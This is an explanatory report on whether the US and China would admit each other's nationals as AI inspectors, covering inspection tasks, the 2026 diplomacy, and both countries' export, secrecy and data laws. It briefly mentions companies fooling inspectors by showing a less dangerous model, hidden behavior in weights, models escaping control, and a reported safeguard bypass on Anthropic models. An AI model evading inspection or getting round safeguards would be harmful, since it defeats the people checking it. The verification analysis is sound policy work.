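# Would the United States and China accept each other's nationals as AI inspectors?

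## What an AI inspector would see, and where the two governments stand

An AI inspector is someone a government or international body sends, under an agreement, to check on site whether a state or company is complying with it. The United States and China have no such agreement. Their companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, and people in both countries worry that these models could help someone attack computer networks or make weapons, or could escape their operators' control. If the two governments agreed to limit what their companies build, each would want to know whether the other was complying. They could send inspectors to find out, but the host state, where the inspection takes place, would have to decide whether to admit its rival's nationals.

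### What there is to see

A company trains a large AI model on a training cluster, which is a set of thousands of specialised chips in a data center, linked by fast cables so that they work much like one machine. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars. A new model starts as a vast collection of random numbers. The cluster runs text, images or practice problems through the model, measures how wrong the results are, and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Copying them is easy, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

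Training code runs the training process. It sets the model's architecture (how the numbers connect), the mix and order of the training data, and the size of each adjustment to those numbers. It also contains many smaller choices that engineers reached through expensive trial and error. Understanding the code would help a rival build future models as well as current ones, whereas stealing the weights would give it only the current model.

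How much of this an inspector would see depends on the task. The possible tasks range roughly from counting hardware, which would reveal the least, to examining weights, which would reveal the most.

For a count, inspectors walk the aisles with the company's declared inventory, tally the servers and read serial numbers off a sample of the chips. They learn whether the declared hardware is there and, if they keep their notes from earlier visits, whether chips have moved in from somewhere else. The count also puts a ceiling on how much training the site can do. Take 100,000 chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If they run at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

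100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations,

a figure that the two governments could compare with whatever limit they had set. A count gives away nothing about how a model works, but it isn't harmless. Visitors see the layout of the building, its cooling and its power feeds, all of which would interest a saboteur. Serial numbers are awkward for China in particular. Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and an American who reads the number off a smuggled chip can ask the manufacturer who first bought it.

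Power and network records give an inspector some idea of what the chips were doing. Training tends to draw power at a high, fairly steady level for weeks, while the power use of a cluster that answers customers' requests rises and falls with their daily activity. Training also creates heavy traffic between chips across the whole cluster. With both sets of records, an inspector might spot an undeclared training run, though an operator could hide one by splitting it between sites or mixing it with other work. The records would also expose sensitive information, most of it commercial: how efficiently the company uses its chips, when its next model is likely to appear, and which customers, some of them possibly military, rent space in the building.

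Training code and logs let an inspector check nearly everything a company has declared about a run, from the model's size and data to whether staff carried out safety tests during training. They also contain most of what the company knows about building models. Even without photographing anything, a skilled inspector could learn from an hour with the logs which of two approaches worked, something the company may have spent months and a large sum finding out.

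Testing a model requires less access than reading its code, so the order of the ladder is only approximate. The inspector gives the model questions and tasks and records its responses, without looking inside. This provides the most direct evidence of danger, because an inspector can find out whether the model is able to break into a protected network, for example, instead of guessing from the amount of computing used to train it. Testing can leak secrets in both directions. Anyone who collects enough answers can train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. A host that records the questions can learn something about what the visiting government knows, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. The company can also cheat simply by presenting a less dangerous model than the one it uses.

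Access to the weights deals with that trick. Inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if even one weight changes, to confirm that the model they tested is the model the company runs. They can also search the weights for hidden behavior that ordinary testing misses, although the methods are still immature. This access also risks leaking the whole model. A one-for-one exchange of visits at this level would expose more on the American side, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download.

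### Why the inspector's nationality matters

A host has some hope of protecting a model's weights with locked rooms, searches for drives and equipment that never leaves the site, because nobody could memorise a trillion weights. But an inspector can remember an idea from the training code and take it home. From then on, the host's protection depends on who the inspector is and where they live.

An inspector's later employment is the most ordinary part of the problem. Almost anyone who can understand training code is someone an AI company would like to hire. A Chinese engineer might spend a month reading logs in Texas and join a Beijing company the next year. The engineer could help that company without breaking any promise, because just knowing what failed saves time. A Chinese host would face the same problem with an American who returned to California after an inspection in Hangzhou.

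Intelligence services are a greater concern, because an inspector may have little choice about helping them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work. The American record also gives a host reason for suspicion. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. To a host, an honest expert who will be questioned by their country's intelligence service after returning home looks much like a trained spy. Both countries already have laws that reflect this worry. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), and China's secrecy laws limit what a foreign visitor may see or take away.

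Suspicion of this kind has narrowed an agreement before. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, believing that American negotiators had told his own that about this many would be enough. The Americans denied having said so. They had been asking for eight to ten, and in early 1963 they lowered their request to seven. Khrushchev refused to go above three and later withdrew the offer, dismissing the inspections as espionage. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which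 each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but underground testing continued.

The two sides' numbers differed by only four visits a year. The negotiators got around the disagreement by banning only what they could check from a distance. That approach would work less well for AI, because a satellite can find a large data center from its size and its power lines but can't see what the chips are computing.

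### The diplomacy of 2026

Washington and Beijing are far from negotiating the number of inspection visits. When President Donald Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, described this as a promise to end a two-year freeze. Officials had last held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and later that year the two countries had agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. The Chinese announcement in May gave no details of what the talks would cover. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

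In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries' trade teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit, from 23 to 25 September, ended with a Chinese list of eight outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the seventh, which is three sentences long, the two sides would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the White House's wording beside the Chinese. The two nearly match, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and promises the next exchange "by"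 November rather than "in" November.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

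Bessent gave the fullest American preview of November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to swap "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to another ChinaTechNews article, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange then took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should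 start without a human being involved. That agreement rests on his description, reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Xinhua's account reports no agreement on military decisions. As late as 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still gave the next dialogue as due that month. Perhaps the leaders' own conversation was the exchange, or officials met on the sidelines without announcing it. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC include a result from such an exchange.

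None of the three texts, item seven of the September list, the White House's matching sentences on AI, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen, mentions inspection, and nothing in them requires it. Each state decides for itself what to report through an incident channel. Officials can exchange testing methods without letting anyone test a model. The pledge on military decisions would be the hardest to check, because an outsider could confirm it only by looking inside a command system, and it is hard to imagine either military agreeing to that.

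### What officials and scholars say about checking

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted by aisafetychina, supports mutual exchange on incident reports, model evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But she wrote that China would not accept being drawn into review or compliance "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of scientists. Her objection is to who writes the rules, and she doesn't say whether China would accept checks it had helped to design.

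Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing have proposed more modest steps. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Sun Chenghao wants the understanding on nuclear weapons to grow into detailed working rules for assessing and controlling risk. According to the newsletter, such views aren't government policy. The 2024 understanding did not address how either side would know that the other was following the rules, a question that Sun's proposal raises.

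A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, came closer to answering it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) discussed the agenda for November and proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, and what should happen when one side fails to report. That last item assumes that somebody will discover the failure, but the commentary doesn't say who or how.

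The Chinese government's statements concern the forum for AI governance more than the method of inspection. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, stressed the central role of the United Nations and said that China was ready to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that on 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. China would presumably object in the same way to an inspection scheme drawn up by Washington and its allies.

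The first obstacle on the American side is that the president wants few limits that an inspector could enforce, and without limits there is nothing to inspect. In September Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Some American politicians would go further than the White House. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might move slowly and that his state could go first, building trust and a framework for others to adopt.

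The United States also doubts that China would keep its word, a long-standing American complaint in arms control. In 2020, the State Department's yearly compliance report questioned whether China's activity at the Lop Nur nuclear test site met the "zero-yield" standard, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. On AI, Bessent has framed the concern more as one of rivalry, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent remotely.

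An American official who distrusts Chinese promises has good reason to want American inspectors inside Chinese data centers, but would probably not welcome Chinese inspectors in Texas. Cai's first condition for any cooperation is reciprocity.

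## What American law says about a Chinese inspector in a US data center

No general American law bars a Chinese citizen from visiting a private data center, so the owner decides who comes in. Federal law starts to matter when a visitor learns certain kinds of information, or when the building is used for secret government work. This section considers a hypothetical case in which the two governments have signed an inspection agreement and China sends an engineer, a Chinese citizen who lives in China, to a commercial training cluster in Texas. The engineer works through the tasks described above, from counting chips to examining model weights.

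American consular officers must refuse a visa to anyone they have reasonable grounds to believe is coming to break the laws on exporting technology, so a Chinese inspector's visa would depend partly on what the inspection would reveal.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a thing, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe. If a company shows a controlled blueprint to a Chinese citizen in Texas, the rules treat this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The company needs a license, just as if it had emailed the blueprint to Shanghai, unless the rules exempt deemed exports of that item.

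Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item, by eye or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code. Passing on the same information in speech or writing also counts. A visitor who looks at a sealed server and learns nothing about how to build one has therefore received no release. The definition was broader before the Bureau rewrote it in 2016. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces an older version that counted foreigners' visual inspection of American equipment without requiring that the inspection reveal anything.

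The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer who was born in Wuhan and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. It doesn't apply to American citizens, green card holders (permanent residents of the United States), or refugees and others with protected status. Many Chinese citizens in American laboratories are exempt because they have green cards, but the rule would apply to an official whom Beijing sends for a month.

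The regulations don't apply to published information, no matter who reads it. Published information includes textbooks, conference papers, open-source training software, and models whose weights anyone can download.

### Through the building

The company should need no license to let a Chinese inspector count its chips. A chip is a product, and the company exports it by shipping it, not by letting someone look at it. A visitor can't learn how to make a chip from the outside of a server. Even watching the machines run wouldn't give the inspector "use" technology as the regulations define it, because the Bureau reads that definition as requiring information on all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

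The Commerce Department requires a license to ship advanced AI chips, or the technology for making them, to China. But *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, as it appeared in June 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, exempts deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Other controls can still cover some of the same information. In particular, a company needs a license to give a Chinese citizen the know-how for the newest kind of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Chip factories and design offices have that know-how, but a data center normally doesn't, so the inspector is unlikely to encounter it.

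The United States has changed its rules on advanced chips several times in 2026, but the changes cover buying and renting chips and don't address who may inspect them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In May, the bureau confirmed that its license requirement also applies to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The November limits on renting chips abroad apply above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

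Most of what the inspector could learn from power and network records is business information, not technology in the legal sense. Trade-secret law protects this information against theft, but it isn't theft if the company hands the information over under an agreement. The company's contracts with customers may still forbid the disclosure.

The Commerce Department's list of controlled items has no entry for the training code of a general-purpose language model, and unlisted software can usually go to China without a license. The exceptions depend on who receives the code and why. A license is required if, for example, the code is for military intelligence, and Commerce can impose the same requirement on a particular company by letter if it sees too high a risk of that use. For an inspector, the restrictions depend mainly on the employer, because a license could also be required if the inspector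 works for a Chinese institute that Commerce has blacklisted.

The Commerce Department long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export, as long as they don't download the software or receive code or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position through official opinions going back to 2009. An inspector who tests a model by typing questions and reading the replies would seem not to have received an export either.

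In June 2026 Commerce departed from that view for 18 days. On June 12, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that let users access the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Lutnick relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm called a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented, and noted that Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which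 Lutnick had assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and those of some trusted partners, from the Mythos requirement. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly lifted them for deemed exports too, so testing those models needs no license today. But one letter created the requirement overnight, and a Chinese government engineer would fit the military-intelligence ground far better than Anthropic's Canadian customers did.

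In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a separate rule for model weights, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, a threshold that the example run in section 1 would cross. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* reports that officials were to presume refusal for every destination except the United States' close partners. The rule exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries. On paper, a Chinese citizen employed by an American laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without a license, while a Chinese inspector would have needed one and could have expected a refusal.

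The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text, including the control on model weights, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document records that the old rule "has never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the separate classification for weights is gone. The United States now has no standing export control written for model weights. If the engineer only computes a fingerprint of the file, the question would hardly arise under any version of the rules, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.

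An inspector's job is to report home, but the exemptions for deemed exports cover only sharing information with the engineer in Texas. They no longer apply once the engineer carries notes to Beijing or briefs officials there, because the information has then left the country. This makes no difference for a list of serial numbers, but if the notes covered controlled chip technology, the company or agency running the visit would need permission in advance, since it would know where they were going.

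### Where classified work begins

Export rules leave room for licenses and exemptions. The rules on classified information leave a Chinese citizen almost none.

A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it can protect secrets and that no foreign owner could force it to give them up. The people who handle the secrets need personnel clearances, and only American citizens are eligible. An executive order from 1995 allows limited access for foreigners with rare expertise, but only up to the level of secrecy the government would release to their own country, which for a Chinese citizen is practically nothing. The order also requires that investigators be able to check the person's past ten years, which they could not do for someone who had spent those years in Beijing.

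An ordinary commercial cluster doesn't have this problem, because cloud companies usually keep classified work in separate buildings or regions. If the Texas company did classified work in one hall, the engineer could perhaps still visit the others. Staff can escort uncleared visitors through parts of a cleared site after covering or removing classified material. Foreigners who work at such a site for longer than a short visit normally need a written plan that sets out what they may see.

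This creates a gap in an agreement, because a government could declare a hall classified and put a forbidden training run inside. Beijing couldn't tell whether an exclusion was honest unless the agreement allowed some check from outside the hall, such as measuring the power flowing into it. The gap is likely to grow, because the US military and intelligence agencies increasingly use the leading companies' models.

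### Who could remove the obstacles

An export license permits a company to show things to a foreigner but doesn't require it to, so under present law inspections would depend on the company's consent. The US government could get that consent by making it a condition of federal contracts. To make an unwilling company admit inspectors, the government would probably need an act of Congress with a procedure for warrants, like the one passed for chemical inspections in 1998.

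Where export rules do apply, Commerce can often settle the matter alone by granting a license for a named inspector and a named site. It has also written standing permissions, called license exceptions, for some international inspections. The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains two. The nuclear exception allows companies to send goods and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency for its inspections, but it doesn't cover what an inspector learns on site. The chemical exception covers technology that foreign members of an inspection team learn about by looking at American equipment or talking to staff, provided that everyone strictly protects business secrets. It excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States.

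Neither would cover an AI inspector, but another paragraph of the same exception might. It allows exports that carry out a US government program with a foreign government, if the program is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". When a private company does the exporting, the agreement must be in force, the head of the responsible agency must approve in writing what the company may release, and the company must have a contract with the agency. The eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in its July 2026 text, leaves only this part of the exception available for controlled AI-chip technology going to China. On a generous reading, an administration that had signed an inspection agreement could admit Chinese engineers without changing the export regulations.

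A careful administration would probably prefer to write a new paragraph modelled on the chemical one, so that companies knew what was allowed. This could be done quickly, as the Bureau put its November rule on public display on the 16th, brought it into force on the 19th and is taking comments afterwards. The president could also amend the order on clearances, but would probably have little reason to do so for Chinese inspectors when they could be kept out of the classified halls instead.

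Congress could use a single sentence in a spending bill to stop an AI inspection program that the White House had already agreed to. Since 2011, a clause in NASA's yearly budget, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China or on hosting official Chinese visitors unless it first certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the contact carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. A law of December 2024 keeps Chinese citizens out of the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy grants a waiver. Concern about Chinese nuclear espionage goes back at least to the Cox report of 1999.

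### How Washington has treated Chinese nationals since 2025

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access, so they told an American "digital escort" with a security clearance what to do, and the escort typed the commands. Many of the escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers and couldn't tell a repair from an attack. Within days Microsoft stopped using China-based staff for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ended the practice and ordered an audit, and in December Congress wrote a ban into the annual defense law.

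An AI inspection would rely on much the same arrangement, with a local escort supervising a skilled foreigner. Inspectors would pose less risk than Microsoft's engineers in one respect, because they would look at the systems without altering them. But the episode makes the quality of the escorts a serious concern, since an escort who can't follow the training code won't know when to stop the inspector.

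NASA went further in September 2025 and barred Chinese citizens with valid US visas from its buildings, networks and materials. Some were contractors or university researchers who had worked on its projects for years, and Beijing had not sent any of them. NASA said it acted to protect the security of its work, and it did not publicly accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

Policy has also moved the other way, sometimes within months. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in sensitive fields. By August Trump was saying 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The rise and fall of the Anthropic letter in June 2026 fits this pattern. A Chinese negotiator would have reason to doubt that an inspector admitted one year could return the next, and might want the right of entry written into a treaty or statute, which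 is harder to withdraw than a license.

### The Chinese engineers already inside

Chinese citizens already do much of the work an inspector would check. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these people have since become Americans. Still, what happened after the June letter suggests that it would be hard to separate companies from their foreign staff and users. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and turned the models off for everyone.

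American law doesn't bar people from a company's secrets solely because they are Chinese citizens. A Chinese citizen may spend years writing training code in San Francisco, so it seems odd to refuse a Chinese inspector who wants to count chips in Texas for a day and would see far less.

The argument is less convincing on security. The company chooses its employees, pays them and can dismiss them. Most have homes and careers in the United States, and American courts can punish them if they steal. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than a thousand pages of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers for the benefit of Chinese firms. An inspector, by contrast, would be chosen by Beijing, report to it and return to China afterward, and the agreement might well give them immunity from arrest.

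*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes the "large fraction" of Chinese nationals among researchers at the leading American laboratories as an insider threat, because the Chinese government is known to pressure people with family or money in China. Drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, it concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of these laboratories. Anyone persuaded by this would want fewer Chinese employees and would not see their presence as a reason to admit inspectors. But the claim also weakens the objection to a limited visit, because if China already has people inside, it would learn very little new from an escorted count of chips.

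In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Lohn (2026) lists the unwritten know-how of AI training among the things China might want to steal. But Lohn also urges Congress to attract and keep foreign researchers, because any researcher who stays in the United States is unavailable to China. That is a good argument for employing Chinese engineers, but it doesn't support admitting Chinese inspectors, who would be expected to go home.

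The important difference is therefore whom the visitor works for, and the deemed-export rule is a poor guide to that. Beijing could hire an American citizen as its inspector, and the rule would not apply to that person. Export law would still apply to any controlled technology in the report the inspector sent to China, and the company in Texas would have just as much reason to watch what the inspector wrote down.

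## What Chinese law says about an American inspector in a Chinese data center

Suppose the same agreement also sends an American engineer, who works for a US government agency, to a private AI company's training cluster near Hangzhou. The engineer asks for a list of the chips, the logs of a recent training run, and a chance to test the model. The company in Texas could have met most of these requests without a license, but the company in Hangzhou would have to consider at least five national laws, most of them new or rewritten since 2020. Its lawyers would probably advise it to hand over nothing until the government had approved in writing.

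### An espionage law that covers the whole visit

China's Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence. The revised version, the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), took effect on 1 July 2023. Its Article 4 also protects "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", but does not define those interests. The NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence center, warned American companies and researchers that this wording could cover almost any document.

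This kind of espionage still requires someone to steal the material, spy it out, or buy or supply it illegally. An inspector who receives a chip list openly, under an agreement that China has signed, does none of these things.

The engineer's contacts at home are a bigger problem. Under the same article, anyone who accepts a task from a foreign "espionage organization" commits espionage, even if the task is trivial. If a CIA analyst asks the engineer before the flight to look out for a particular brand of network switch, the engineer has accepted a task. American intelligence agencies would certainly want to read the inspection reports, and they would very likely send a question in advance at some point.

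The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, enforces this law. The penalty for minor cases is up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. The ministry can also deport foreigners, who then cannot return for ten years, and its deportation decisions are final. Serious cases go to the courts. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally passing state secrets or intelligence abroad normally carries a sentence of five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases.

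### The chip list

A list of chips shows where China gets its hardware. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation that deals with this kind of supply-chain information. Article 13 bars anyone, Chinese or foreign, from collecting such information in China in ways that break existing rules, according to *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* by the law firm CMS. CMS thinks the wording is vague enough to cover routine factory audits. Steptoe argues in *Two regulations, one direction* that Article 13 adds no ban of its own and leaves lawful audits alone, though it makes the consequences more serious for an audit that breaches an older law.

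Among the older laws, the Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, matters most for a chip list. Under Article 32, people in China may send information related to export controls abroad only by lawful means, and may not send it at all if it could endanger national security or interests. Serial numbers would help American officials trace smuggled chips, so the article could well cover the engineer's list. Article 14 of the supply-chain regulation also allows Beijing to sanction people who help design or carry out foreign restrictions on Chinese supply chains, and to refuse them entry, so an inspector on loan from the Commerce Department's export bureau might never get a visa.

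A chip list also becomes more sensitive when it is combined with lists from other sites. NPC Observer's (2024) comparison of the old and new State Secrets Law shows that the 2024 revision added an article on data that become secret only when combined (Article 36). One cluster's inventory may be ordinary business information, but the inventories of every large cluster in the country would together show how much computing power China has for AI and how much of it depends on American chips. Beijing could plausibly call that a state secret. An agreement that capped each side's total computing power would require combining inventories in this way.

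The same revision, in force since 1 May 2024, brought "work secrets" into the law. Article 64 covers information that government bodies produce or obtain in their work and that would do some harm if it got out, but is not a state secret. Foreign businesses worried that the term could cover almost anything. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it applies mainly to government bodies, and notes that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise says the revision as a whole mainly affects agencies and companies with access to state secrets.

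On that reading, the Hangzhou company's own chip list is not a work secret. But the engineer would want to compare it with other records, such as a ministry's register of large clusters or the power company's allocation records, and a register that officials compiled could well be a work secret.

### The training logs

Reading the logs raises the Chinese version of the deemed-export problem. Article 2 of the Export Control Law covers transferring controlled goods and technology out of China, and also covers Chinese citizens or companies supplying them to a foreign person or organisation. The wording does not limit the second case to foreigners outside China, so showing controlled technical data to the engineer in Hangzhou can require a license, as sending it to Boston would.

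It is less certain whether export controls cover the logs. China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and in 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations and for "AI interactive interfaces". The first entry gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. It is unclear whether the second covers training a chatbot.

Officials have shown they are willing to use their powers broadly. In April 2026 China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, apparently over concern about losing advanced technology, according to the Associated Press report *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026).

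If the logs do describe controlled technology, the data rules apply as well. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese center that studies export controls, reported that a new Chinese standard counts data about export-controlled technology as "important data". The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) sets special rules for sending such data abroad (Article 31), which in practice means a government security review. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million (Article 46). The engineer might need one permission to read the logs and another to take notes home. Multinationals already face this problem because the transfer limits also apply to their internal investigations, according to Chen (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

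Personal data should be easier to deal with. Logs can contain the names of the engineers who started each run, and the training data may include users' conversations. When a company relies on consent to send personal data abroad, the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, generally requires each person's separate consent to the transfer. Larger transfers also need an official review, a standard contract or a certificate. Rules for the certificates took effect on 1 January 2026. An inspector rarely needs to know who started a run, so the company could delete the engineers' names.

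Finally, the logs could be state secrets. Science and technology is one of the seven fields in Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). A private company's records become secret only if an authorised body classifies them, however valuable they are. Under the 2025 rules on classifying state secrets, which took effect on 1 May that year, officials are to classify as little as possible and to do so precisely. A company that trains models for the military or for a state research program would still have a lot of material that no foreigner could see.

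### Testing the model and taking the results home

The third request may be the easiest, because many Chinese companies publish their weights. The engineer could download such a model and test it in California without asking anybody in China. In Hangzhou, the engineer would only need to confirm that the company runs the model it published, by checking a fingerprint of the weights file.

If the model is unpublished, the company could let the engineer type questions into it, but the answers, the logs and the chip list are all data stored in China. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give such data to a foreign "judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval. That phrase would probably cover an engineer from the Commerce Department's export bureau, which investigates violations and helps to punish them, but it might not cover one from an American standards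 laboratory. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a matching ban.

A company that wrongly assumes it does not need approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business license, and the managers responsible can be fined personally. A company that wants approval may not know whom to ask, because the Data Security Law does not identify the authority that grants it, as Gibson Dunn (2021) noted when the law was new.

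### Who can give permission

The Chinese government can approve exceptions to most of these bans. Article 36 of the Data Security Law directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The Ministry of Commerce can license exports of controlled technology. Under the State Secrets Law, officials can approve taking secret documents abroad (Article 28) or opening a closed site to outsiders (Article 40). Article 32 of the Export Control Law allows no exceptions for harmful information, but the government decides what is harmful.

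The 2024 revision also made the procedure for sharing secrets with foreigners more flexible. The 2010 text in NPC Observer's comparison named the authorities that had to approve the sharing and required a confidentiality agreement. Article 37 of the current law refers only to "relevant state provisions", which the government can rewrite without the legislature's approval.

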